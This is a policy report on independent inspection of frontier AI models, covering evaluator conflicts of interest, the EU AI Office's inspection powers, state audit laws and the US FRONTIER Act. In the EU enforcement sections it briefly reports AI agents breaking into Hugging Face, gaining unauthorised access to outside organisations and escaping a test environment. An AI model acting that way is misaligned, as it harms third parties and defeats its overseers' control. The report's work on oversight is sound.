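Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. The network launched in San Diego in late 2025 with AEF-1, a new standard for independent evaluations that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. METR contributed to the standard.

A shared minimum standard could give evaluators considerable bargaining power. A developer can replace a single evaluator that refuses a contract allowing it to suppress findings, but if all the respected evaluators refuse, the developer must improve the terms or go without a credible report. However, AEF-1 is voluntary, and a developer can still hire an organisation outside the forum. Evaluators also wrote the standard for themselves, and they need to keep working with developers. The standard would be stronger if a law or a large customer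 required evaluations to meet it.

### Independence from government

UK AISI and CAISI do not need developers' fees, but ministers and officials decide their budgets, their leaders and much of their work. Government inspectors therefore face a pressure similar to that on a private inspector who wants to be rehired. They could lose funding or their jobs if a finding embarrasses the government.

Both institutes belong to departments that want AI companies to succeed. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 about using AI in public services. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business. When the department renamed CAISI in June 2025, it also gave the institute the task of resisting foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome to American technology.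 An agency with that task might be tempted to judge American models leniently and Chinese ones harshly.

The emphasis of their joint work has changed as well. According to their network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It now concentrates on the science of evaluation, to build trust and support "confident adoption". Better measurement is useful to any inspector, and a new name is weak evidence of political pressure. The reported White House request that American developers withhold models from UK AISI is much stronger evidence.

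A government inspectorate would be better protected if a law set out its duties, gave its head a fixed term and funded it for several years at a time. The law should also require the inspectorate to publish its main findings without a minister's approval. For example, the NTSB, which does not approve or promote aircraft, openly criticised the FAA over the Alaska Airlines door plug blowout.

Testers who use classified information cannot publish everything, and elected governments are entitled to set policy on national security. This justifies a secret annex, which a committee of legislators from more than one party could read, but it doesn't justify letting officials change a finding about what a model can do.

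Laws cannot fully protect an agency's independence. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although his term was due to run until 2029. Having two governments test the same model adds some protection, because each can publish findings the other would rather withhold. This works only if neither government can stop the other's tests.

### An industry levy

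Developers could pay into a common fund instead of paying their own inspectors. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes such a fund, called the AI Assessment Fund, because charitable money is unpredictable and too small for the work needed. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring together its founding members and provide the first money.

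The problem is that the industry would still control the fund. Even developers who compete for customers may all want cheap, lenient inspections, and they could cut their contributions after a series of bad reports. The forum has also argued for giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, so it would be an odd choice to run the fund permanently.

A compulsory levy, like the PCAOB's fee, would avoid most of this. The industry could still lobby for a lower rate, as it can with the NRC's fees, but that would do little to help a single developer with a bad report. Even a compulsory levy would do little to reduce the incentive to be lenient if each developer still picked its own inspector, because the inspector's next job would still depend on pleasing the developer.

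### Assignment by a regulator

Random assignment is the most direct answer to the formula because it removes the inspector's gain from pleasing the developer. The main difficulty in AI is the shortage of inspectors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms for a few hundred factories in the experiment's first year, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model well, and they have different skills. A lottery might assign experts in biological weapons to test a model's cybersecurity, or let a team with weak security see a developer's most valuable secrets.

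A regulator could deal with this by keeping a list of approved inspectors for each subject and choosing only from the relevant list. Developers could object to an inspector on security grounds, but someone else would decide whether the objection was justified. Inspectors also need time to learn how a developer works. For complex fields such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. The regulator would also need to stop inspectors from selling other services to the developers they might inspect, because the hope of that work would again give them a reason to please those developers.

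Some people defend letting developers choose their evaluators because an evaluator known for accuracy is worth more to an honest developer. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with such a reputation charged higher prices even in Gujarat, but auditors there still filed many false reports. Reputation probably works better in AI, where journalists closely follow the reports of the few evaluators, but much of the evidence is confidential, so the public would have trouble telling a careful report from a careless one.

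Even an inspector with no conflicts of interest is of little use if the law requires only a trivial check, so whoever assigns the inspector must also set a worthwhile task. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Its example is New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

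### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation makes an inspector move to another company after a set time, and a cooling-off period makes people wait before they inspect a former employer or take a job with a company they inspected. Since 2016, the EU has required listed companies to change audit firms, usually after ten years, although member states can allow longer.

Gujarat shows that rotation alone may not be enough. Auditors there were falsifying 29% of readings even though the three-year limit was already in force. A factory that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one, and an auditor who lost one client wanted a good reputation with the next. Rotation also wastes knowledge, because an inspector may need months to understand a developer's training systems, which change quickly.

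Random assignment does not stop an inspector from forming friendships and habits over years at one company, so rotation is still useful. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits inspectors to seven years at a plant for this reason. An AI regulator could replace part of a team each year, so that newcomers learn from those who remain.

Cooling-off periods have a similar drawback, since a long wait would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. Someone who leaves OpenAI could perhaps inspect other developers immediately but have to wait before inspecting OpenAI. When an inspector leaves to join a developer, a public employer could pay part of their salary during the wait. That would be expensive, but losing good candidates who fear being unable to work for a year would be worse.

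### An auditor of auditors

A regulator could also leave developers free to choose their inspectors and concentrate on catching bad inspections, as the PCAOB does. This would raise q, the chance of exposure. With the invented numbers from earlier, raising q from 5% to 20% would reduce the loss needed to deter leniency from $18 million to $4.5 million.

Critics can reasonably ask who would inspect the second inspector. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to review. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG helped get the lists. An auditor that knows which audits reviewers will choose can do those properly and neglect the others.

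The second inspector can be imperfect, though, as long as it is hard to predict and does not depend on the same people for its income. In Gujarat, the second inspectors were engineering colleges that were not allowed to audit the factories in the experiment. For AI, the regulator could wait until an evaluator had submitted its report, then choose a fifth of its tests and ask a second team to repeat them. At the costs estimated for a limited (AAL-1) audit, this would add about $60,000 to $120,000. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that was tested and give the second team the same access, which only a legal duty could guarantee.

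### Compulsory insurance

The proposal that differs most from the others would require developers to insure themselves against the harm their models cause. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law and AI republished in 2026, presents this as an alternative to independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that governments would license to assess developers. Gillian Hadfield, an early advocate of the IVO approach, calls it "regulatory markets". The government chooses the safety outcomes, and private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve them. Supporters of IVOs argue that private bodies understand the technology better than officials do and can update their standards faster.

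The essay objects that most such plans, including the FRONTIER Act now before Congress, would let developers choose and pay the IVO that certifies them. Under compulsory insurance, the party judging the risk would have its own capital at stake. Before covering a developer, an insurer would want to inspect its models or hire someone to do so. A developer that refused inspection would pay more or get no cover. An insurer that won customers by being lenient would charge too little and lose money when claims came in, even if nobody had exposed its leniency.

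This works well for harms that are fairly common and not too large, but in a catastrophe the insurer loses no more than the policy limit. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and the developer has $1 billion of cover. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million, so it has a reason to care about only 2% of the harm. The insurer would also have very little past data for estimating that 1%, and the developer would tend to buy from whichever insurer had estimated the lowest risk. If the developer is not legally liable for some kind of damage, the insurer has no reason to look for it.

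Nuclear power has a partial solution. US plant operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site, and the whole industry shares further losses, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch each other as well as themselves. But nuclear insurers did not replace the NRC's inspectors. AI insurers would be most useful for risks such as fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, where claims would soon show whether an insurer had judged a developer correctly. For a disaster that might happen once or never, the public would still need an inspector whose pay did not depend on the developer's choice.

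## Inspection powers already in law

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a developer that refuses. No American AI law gives a government agency the same power over frontier models. Illinois comes closest, with a requirement for outside audits that starts in 2028. The federal government still relies on developers to give access to their models voluntarily.

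### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for these models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

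The mildest power is to demand documents. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, lets the Commission request the technical documentation that developers must keep and anything else it needs to judge whether they have complied. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. METR asked Anthropic some similar questions in its 2025 assurance checklist, but METR could not fine anyone for a wrong answer.

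The AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the office to first consult the AI Board, on which the EU's member states sit. Because an evaluation needs a specific reason, a developer could release many models without any of them being evaluated.

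The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives its entry into force as 10 August. The Commission may ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while it runs, which would allow experiments like the one in which Apollo Research edited o3's reasoning. The Commission can demand access to everything the developer's own employees can use, and the developer may not impose limits that seriously obstruct the evaluation.

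The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that could read the tests in its logs could train its model to pass them.

On paper, these terms are better than any that outside testers are known to have obtained by agreement. The Commission decides what access is appropriate for an evaluation under the Act and how soon the developer must provide it, whereas in Transluce's pilot OpenAI decides whether to grant a request for more access.

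The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, so the developer does not choose its inspector. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would exclude much of a small field, since Apollo Research charges developers for evaluations and other leading evaluators work under agreements with them.

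Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk revealed by an evaluation. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. The Act describes these as requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million for refusing access. That should persuade most companies to cooperate, but a developer that expected an evaluation to take a very profitable model off the market might prefer the fine. Fining also takes time, because the Commission must first send its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to answer. The developer can later challenge the fine in the EU's Court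 of Justice.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission may, without first opening formal proceedings, order the developer to keep a model off the market. This is the closest EU law comes to a power to stop a frontier model's release. A developer might contest such an order, because the power appears in the Commission's rules for implementing the Act, while the Act itself refers only to requesting restrictions.

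### Whether the powers cover unreleased models

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission takes a broad view of the Act, telling Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

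Legal experts disagree on whether the AI Office's powers extend to models that are not yet on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market, so using the powers before that point "raises complex interpretive questions".

Each side can cite the text of the Act. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen long before release. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though it is much less clear whether that includes a test that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment and did not.

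Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in July. On the Commission's reading, the AI Office could ask to examine the model in January if it had grounds to. On the narrowest reading, it would have to wait until July, and by then the model could have done the kind of damage that worries Apollo Research. The office would find it even harder to examine a model that the developer never sells.

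### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. The office asked how developers protect their models, whether they let independent outsiders test them, and how they monitor the models after release.

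OpenAI and Anthropic received closer attention because of incidents during their own tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A private evaluator could only have asked again or complained in its report.

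On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier also mentioned its strongest powers, saying that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

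On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Any case would probably test the research exclusion, since both break-ins happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

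Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the three main powers as designed to escalate. The Commission has so far taken only the first step with OpenAI and Anthropic. Four months is not long for a new regulator to build a case that will survive in court, so the Commission is not necessarily being timid. But it still depends on the companies for information, and companies do not always report what they should. Soares reports that Brussels has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code.

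Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims, such as those about computing use. That would take more people. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the office needs more money, expertise and political support.

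### The Code of Practice on outside evaluators

Developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, while Meta declined in 2025 and must show compliance another way.

The Code's safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risk. Before releasing one, a signatory must run its own tests and also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. These evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and security good enough to handle confidential material.

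One of the Code's two exceptions lets a signatory skip the outside evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. The signatory must compare the two models' risks and benchmark results and know of no difference that would make the new one more dangerous. This is sensible for minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself, and the skipped evaluation might have revealed an error in it.

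The other exception applies if the developer searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. Under this exception, the developer can release the model but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the exception could realistically apply. It could also help a developer whose terms were so restrictive that good evaluators refused them.

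Even when no exception applies, the developer selects the evaluator and may pay it. Around the time of release, signatories send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, but they don't need approval to release it. The European Commission is consulting experts on independence and qualification requirements for evaluators. Strict requirements would make it harder for developers to hire a lenient evaluator.

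### When a high-risk system needs a notified body

The AI Act requires inspection before sale for some AI products, but not for frontier models themselves. The requirement covers certain "high-risk" systems, a category defined by use. The category includes software that sorts job applications or assesses borrowers, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. A company that builds a high-risk product on a frontier model must have the product assessed, but this does not subject the model's developer to the same inspection.

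Most stand-alone high-risk systems do not need an outside inspector under the EU AI Act. The makers of systems for hiring, education, credit or border control check their own systems against the Act, prepare the documents and declare that the systems comply.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, have stricter rules. Their makers can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that the Commission has officially recognised) or common specifications that the Commission has adopted instead. If suitable standards do not exist, or the maker applies only part of them, a notified body must assess the system. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body.

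If a safety law already covers a product, the AI in it is assessed under that law's procedure. For example, if the medical device rules require a notified body to assess a diagnostic system, the same body will also check it against the AI requirements.

The notified body for a biometric system can demand the training and test data, run its own tests and, if other methods are not enough, examine the trained model and its parameters. The maker cannot legally sell the system without the body's certificate. So the Act gives a private inspector of face recognition software a clearer power to block a sale than the AI Office has over a frontier model. The maker still chooses and pays this inspector, just as PIP chose and paid the inspector for its breast implants.

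None of this is in use yet. The EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028.

### Illinois' compulsory audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later and applies only to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins.

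The auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, and the developer must provide all the necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). Voluntary agreements leave the developer to decide what to provide. However, the auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, which the developer could use to restrict access again.

The developer still picks its auditor, so the auditor is still under pressure to be lenient. The developer also largely sets the standard it is audited against. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and that the auditor checks whether they have followed it. A company that promises little will find the audit easy to pass. The auditor can also confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without doing any model testing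 of its own.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest companies the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The audit is yearly and not tied to releases, so a developer could launch several models between audits.

### What California and New York leave out

Illinois took most of its law from California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. SB 53 requires no outside assessment. A large developer must publish a framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Its report on a new frontier model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently report that it used none. But if it promises outside testing in its framework, it must keep that promise or risk a penalty of up to $1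 million.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and lets government bodies verify their claims. The state has few ways to verify them, because SB 53 gives no agency the right to test a model. Developers must report serious incidents and send summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

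New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed an audit requirement like Illinois's, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that developers must report serious incidents to New York within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Faster reporting is useful after an accident but doesn't let anyone look for the fault beforehand.

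All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer that builds an equally capable model with fewer calculations than that could therefore release it without these duties.

### Approving the inspectors first

Connecticut has begun with a pilot that allows for the approval of up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Approval could help customers and courts tell a competent assessor from a poor one, but it does not by itself give an assessor access to a developer. For that, the developer must either invite an assessor or be legally required to hire one. In July 2026, DLA Piper counted the Illinois law as the only AI law in the country with a third-party audit requirement.

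Virginia is moving more slowly. Its legislature considered licensing IVOs but settled for SB 384, which orders a study of how such a system might work.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' early access to their most powerful models, so that agencies can look for dangers to national security and cybersecurity. Developers can legally decline and still release the model.

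A president can use an executive order to impose new duties on private companies only under existing authority from Congress or the Constitution. In 2023, President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Under the new arrangement, agencies can learn more than they did from those reports because they can test the model themselves, but only if the developer takes part.

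### What still needs consent

The table shows the position in December 2026 for frontier models.

| Measure | Who inspects | What they can demand | Before release? | Penalty for refusing | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 91–93 | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Documents and access to the model, up to what employees have | Disputed | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Possibly, by an emergency order |
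| Code of Practice | Evaluators the developer chooses | "Appropriate" access | Yes, with two exceptions | None for not signing, but the Act still applies | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | All necessary materials | Yearly from 2028, whatever the release dates | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No outside inspector | Published frameworks and reports to the state | Only a report by the time of release | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | No |
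| US executive order | Federal agencies | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Yes | None | No |

Only the EU can now compel a frontier developer to open a model to an inspector that the developer did not choose. CAISI, UK AISI and METR all need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, unless the Commission appoints one of them as its expert. An appointed expert would have to keep the developer's secrets, and the procedural rules do not require anyone to publish the results of an evaluation. The EU could therefore learn that a model is dangerous, and make the developer fix it, without the public seeing the evidence.

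## United States bills that would compel inspection

Three proposals in Congress would require outside examination of frontier models, but none has become law. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on private assessors that developers hire. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Anthropic has circulated its own, weaker draft.

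### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it covered developers with revenues above $500 million and required them to publish a safety framework for managing catastrophic risks. It would also have established CAISI by law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The draft included preemption, meaning federal law would override state laws on the same subject. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter".

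Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the revision cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public register of frontier developers. The new version also gave the regulator's job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

The Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the new Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The new Under Secretary would decide who may inspect the largest AI companies, so a confirmation hearing would be a useful chance to ask about ties to those companies.

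LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If this Congress does not pass it before ending in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The yearly compliance audit

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of inspection. The first is a compliance audit for every "large frontier developer". Such a developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and that, over the past three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

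Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit whether it followed the framework. Illinois will require something similar from 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would make it harder for a company to pass its audit by promising very little.

The auditor must get timely access to all the "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information that the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may impose security rules, such as making auditors work on its premises, restricting their note-taking and stopping them from copying or removing documents.

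The bill would bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size could depend on the results. These rules would prevent an auditor from owning the developer's shares or earning a bonus for a good report. But an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again the next year. The bill also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free use of the developer's models would count.

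The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied with its framework, how it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It must justify its redactions in public and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

### The licensed assessor

The second kind of inspection applies only to "very large" developers, those with revenues above $5 billion that spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. In addition to the yearly audit, they must hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) that the Under Secretary has licensed.

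The auditor checks whether a company followed its own rules, while the IVO judges whether those rules and the company's precautions are good enough. A company that followed a weak framework could pass the audit and fail the IVO's assessment. The assessment also covers models used only inside the company, where some of the worst recent incidents began.

The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes without human oversight, or escaping control.

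This standard is very difficult to apply. A cybersecurity expert might estimate the chance that a model helps someone attack a power grid, but would have no special knowledge of how many medicines the same model might help discover. A developer could use optimistic forecasts of the benefits to justify a considerable danger, and an IVO that wanted to please the developer could accept them.

#### What the IVO can see

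A developer must give its IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The developer may impose reasonable security rules, but they must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any material limitation in its report.

The bill does not mention specific kinds of access to a model, such as fine-tuning or access to activations. If an IVO argued that its work required them and the developer disagreed, the IVO could refer the dispute to the US Attorney General, who could ask a court to order compliance and impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. Refusing access for a year could cost $365 million, which is more than a fifth of average annual revenue for a company that only just counts as very large.

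The developer would therefore not have the final say on access, unlike OpenAI in its current pilots. But a court case could easily last longer than a model stays at the frontier, so a developer might still gain by refusing access.

#### Who receives the findings

The IVO must report at least once every six months, and can report more often if it thinks the risk justifies it. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This is a major improvement on METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, because Anthropic could have vetoed at least one of those reviews. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and officials can challenge redactions they consider too broad.

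The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will deal with any recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate, and the developer must include that opinion in its own report to the Under Secretary. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to write rules about when corrective action is compulsory. It does not itself require the developer to make the recommended changes, so weak rules could leave the developer free to ignore the recommendations.

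If the IVO concludes that new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days. If it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

### Whether an IVO could afford to be strict

The developer picks its IVO from the licensed organisations and presumably pays it, since the bill provides no other source of payment. The section on IVOs does not repeat the audit section's ban on financial interests or its rule about payment. Instead, the Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and may license only applicants that have shown their independence from the AI industry. An organisation that earned nearly all its income from three or four developers would have trouble meeting that requirement in the ordinary sense of independence, so whether it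 could get a licence would depend largely on how the Under Secretary interprets the requirement.

The bill's best protection against lenient IVOs is the threat of revoking their licences. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if, among other things, the IVO loses its independence, fails to follow its approved plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or uses methods that have become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models the IVO verified fail to reach the required standard, unless the IVO shows that it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make.

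That last rule gives an IVO a strong reason to report bad news. A lenient report might win it another year's work from one developer, but it could lose all its business as a result. But there may be very few IVOs. If the Under Secretary had licensed only three, revoking one licence could leave a developer with no assessor, so the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke it. The bill requires Congress's audit office, GAO, to report every year on the number of IVOs and their independence, which would at least make a shortage visible.

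Immunity from lawsuits weakens the incentive to be careful. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed IVO for assessing the model carelessly. They could sue it only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

There is a good argument for some immunity. A catastrophe could cause many billions of dollars of damage, more than a small evaluator could pay for or easily insure against. Without protection, the most capable evaluators might not apply for licences. But the July text protects even careless IVOs completely. It could instead have capped their liability at an amount they could insure.

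The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce an IVO's findings. Such a check would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat. The bill appears to allow a second IVO to do it but does not require this.

### Assessments that do not delay a release

Neither inspection is a condition of releasing a model. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the time the model is released, including its risk assessments and how much it used third parties, but it doesn't have to wait for its IVO.

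Suppose an IVO reports every January and July, and the developer finishes a model in February and releases it in April. The public could use the model for three months before the next scheduled report. The IVO has continuing access and might object sooner, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment. But unless someone noticed the problem and acted before April, the developer could go ahead with the release.

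A schedule covers internal use before release, avoids a rush to finish before a launch date, and keeps a shortage of inspectors from holding up every new product. The bill could have kept these advantages and still required a favourable assessment before the riskiest releases.

The IVO assessments could also take years to begin. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. Existing developers would not have to comply until a year after the first licence went to an IVO able to take on a client, so the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified. If the bill passed in July 2027 and the first IVO qualified a year later, assessments might not start until July 2029.

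### Emergency orders

The July text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is "present or impending".

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger left no time. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need a written finding, would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding based on current facts. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by making a small change.

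The developer could demand a hearing within the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A federal court could review a final order, but it could review a provisional one only on constitutional claims. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could be imprisoned for up to ten years.

These are serious powers, but the Secretary could have trouble learning when to use them, because the July text gives government staff no right to test a model themselves. They would depend on IVOs, incident reports from developers and tips from the public. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model and examine it.

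The emergency procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it would also prevent the government from using another law to stop a model on those grounds if the procedure proved too slow or narrow.

### Supporters, critics and the revised bill

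Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the July bill as a way to close the gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them. The bill's supporters want a competitive market of IVOs that could keep up with the technology, but the licensing rules would have to stop IVOs from competing to be the least demanding.

Nat Purser of AVERI, the AI auditing institute, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its "strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases. AVERI has a professional interest in a larger role for auditors, but its support was not automatic, since it had raised concerns about the June draft. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that incidents such as a model breaking out of its developer's testing environment should not be kept secret.

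Preemption was the most controversial part. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that it targeted the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could no longer set their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Companies would have one set of rules, but Illinois would probably lose its audit requirement before anyone had tried it.

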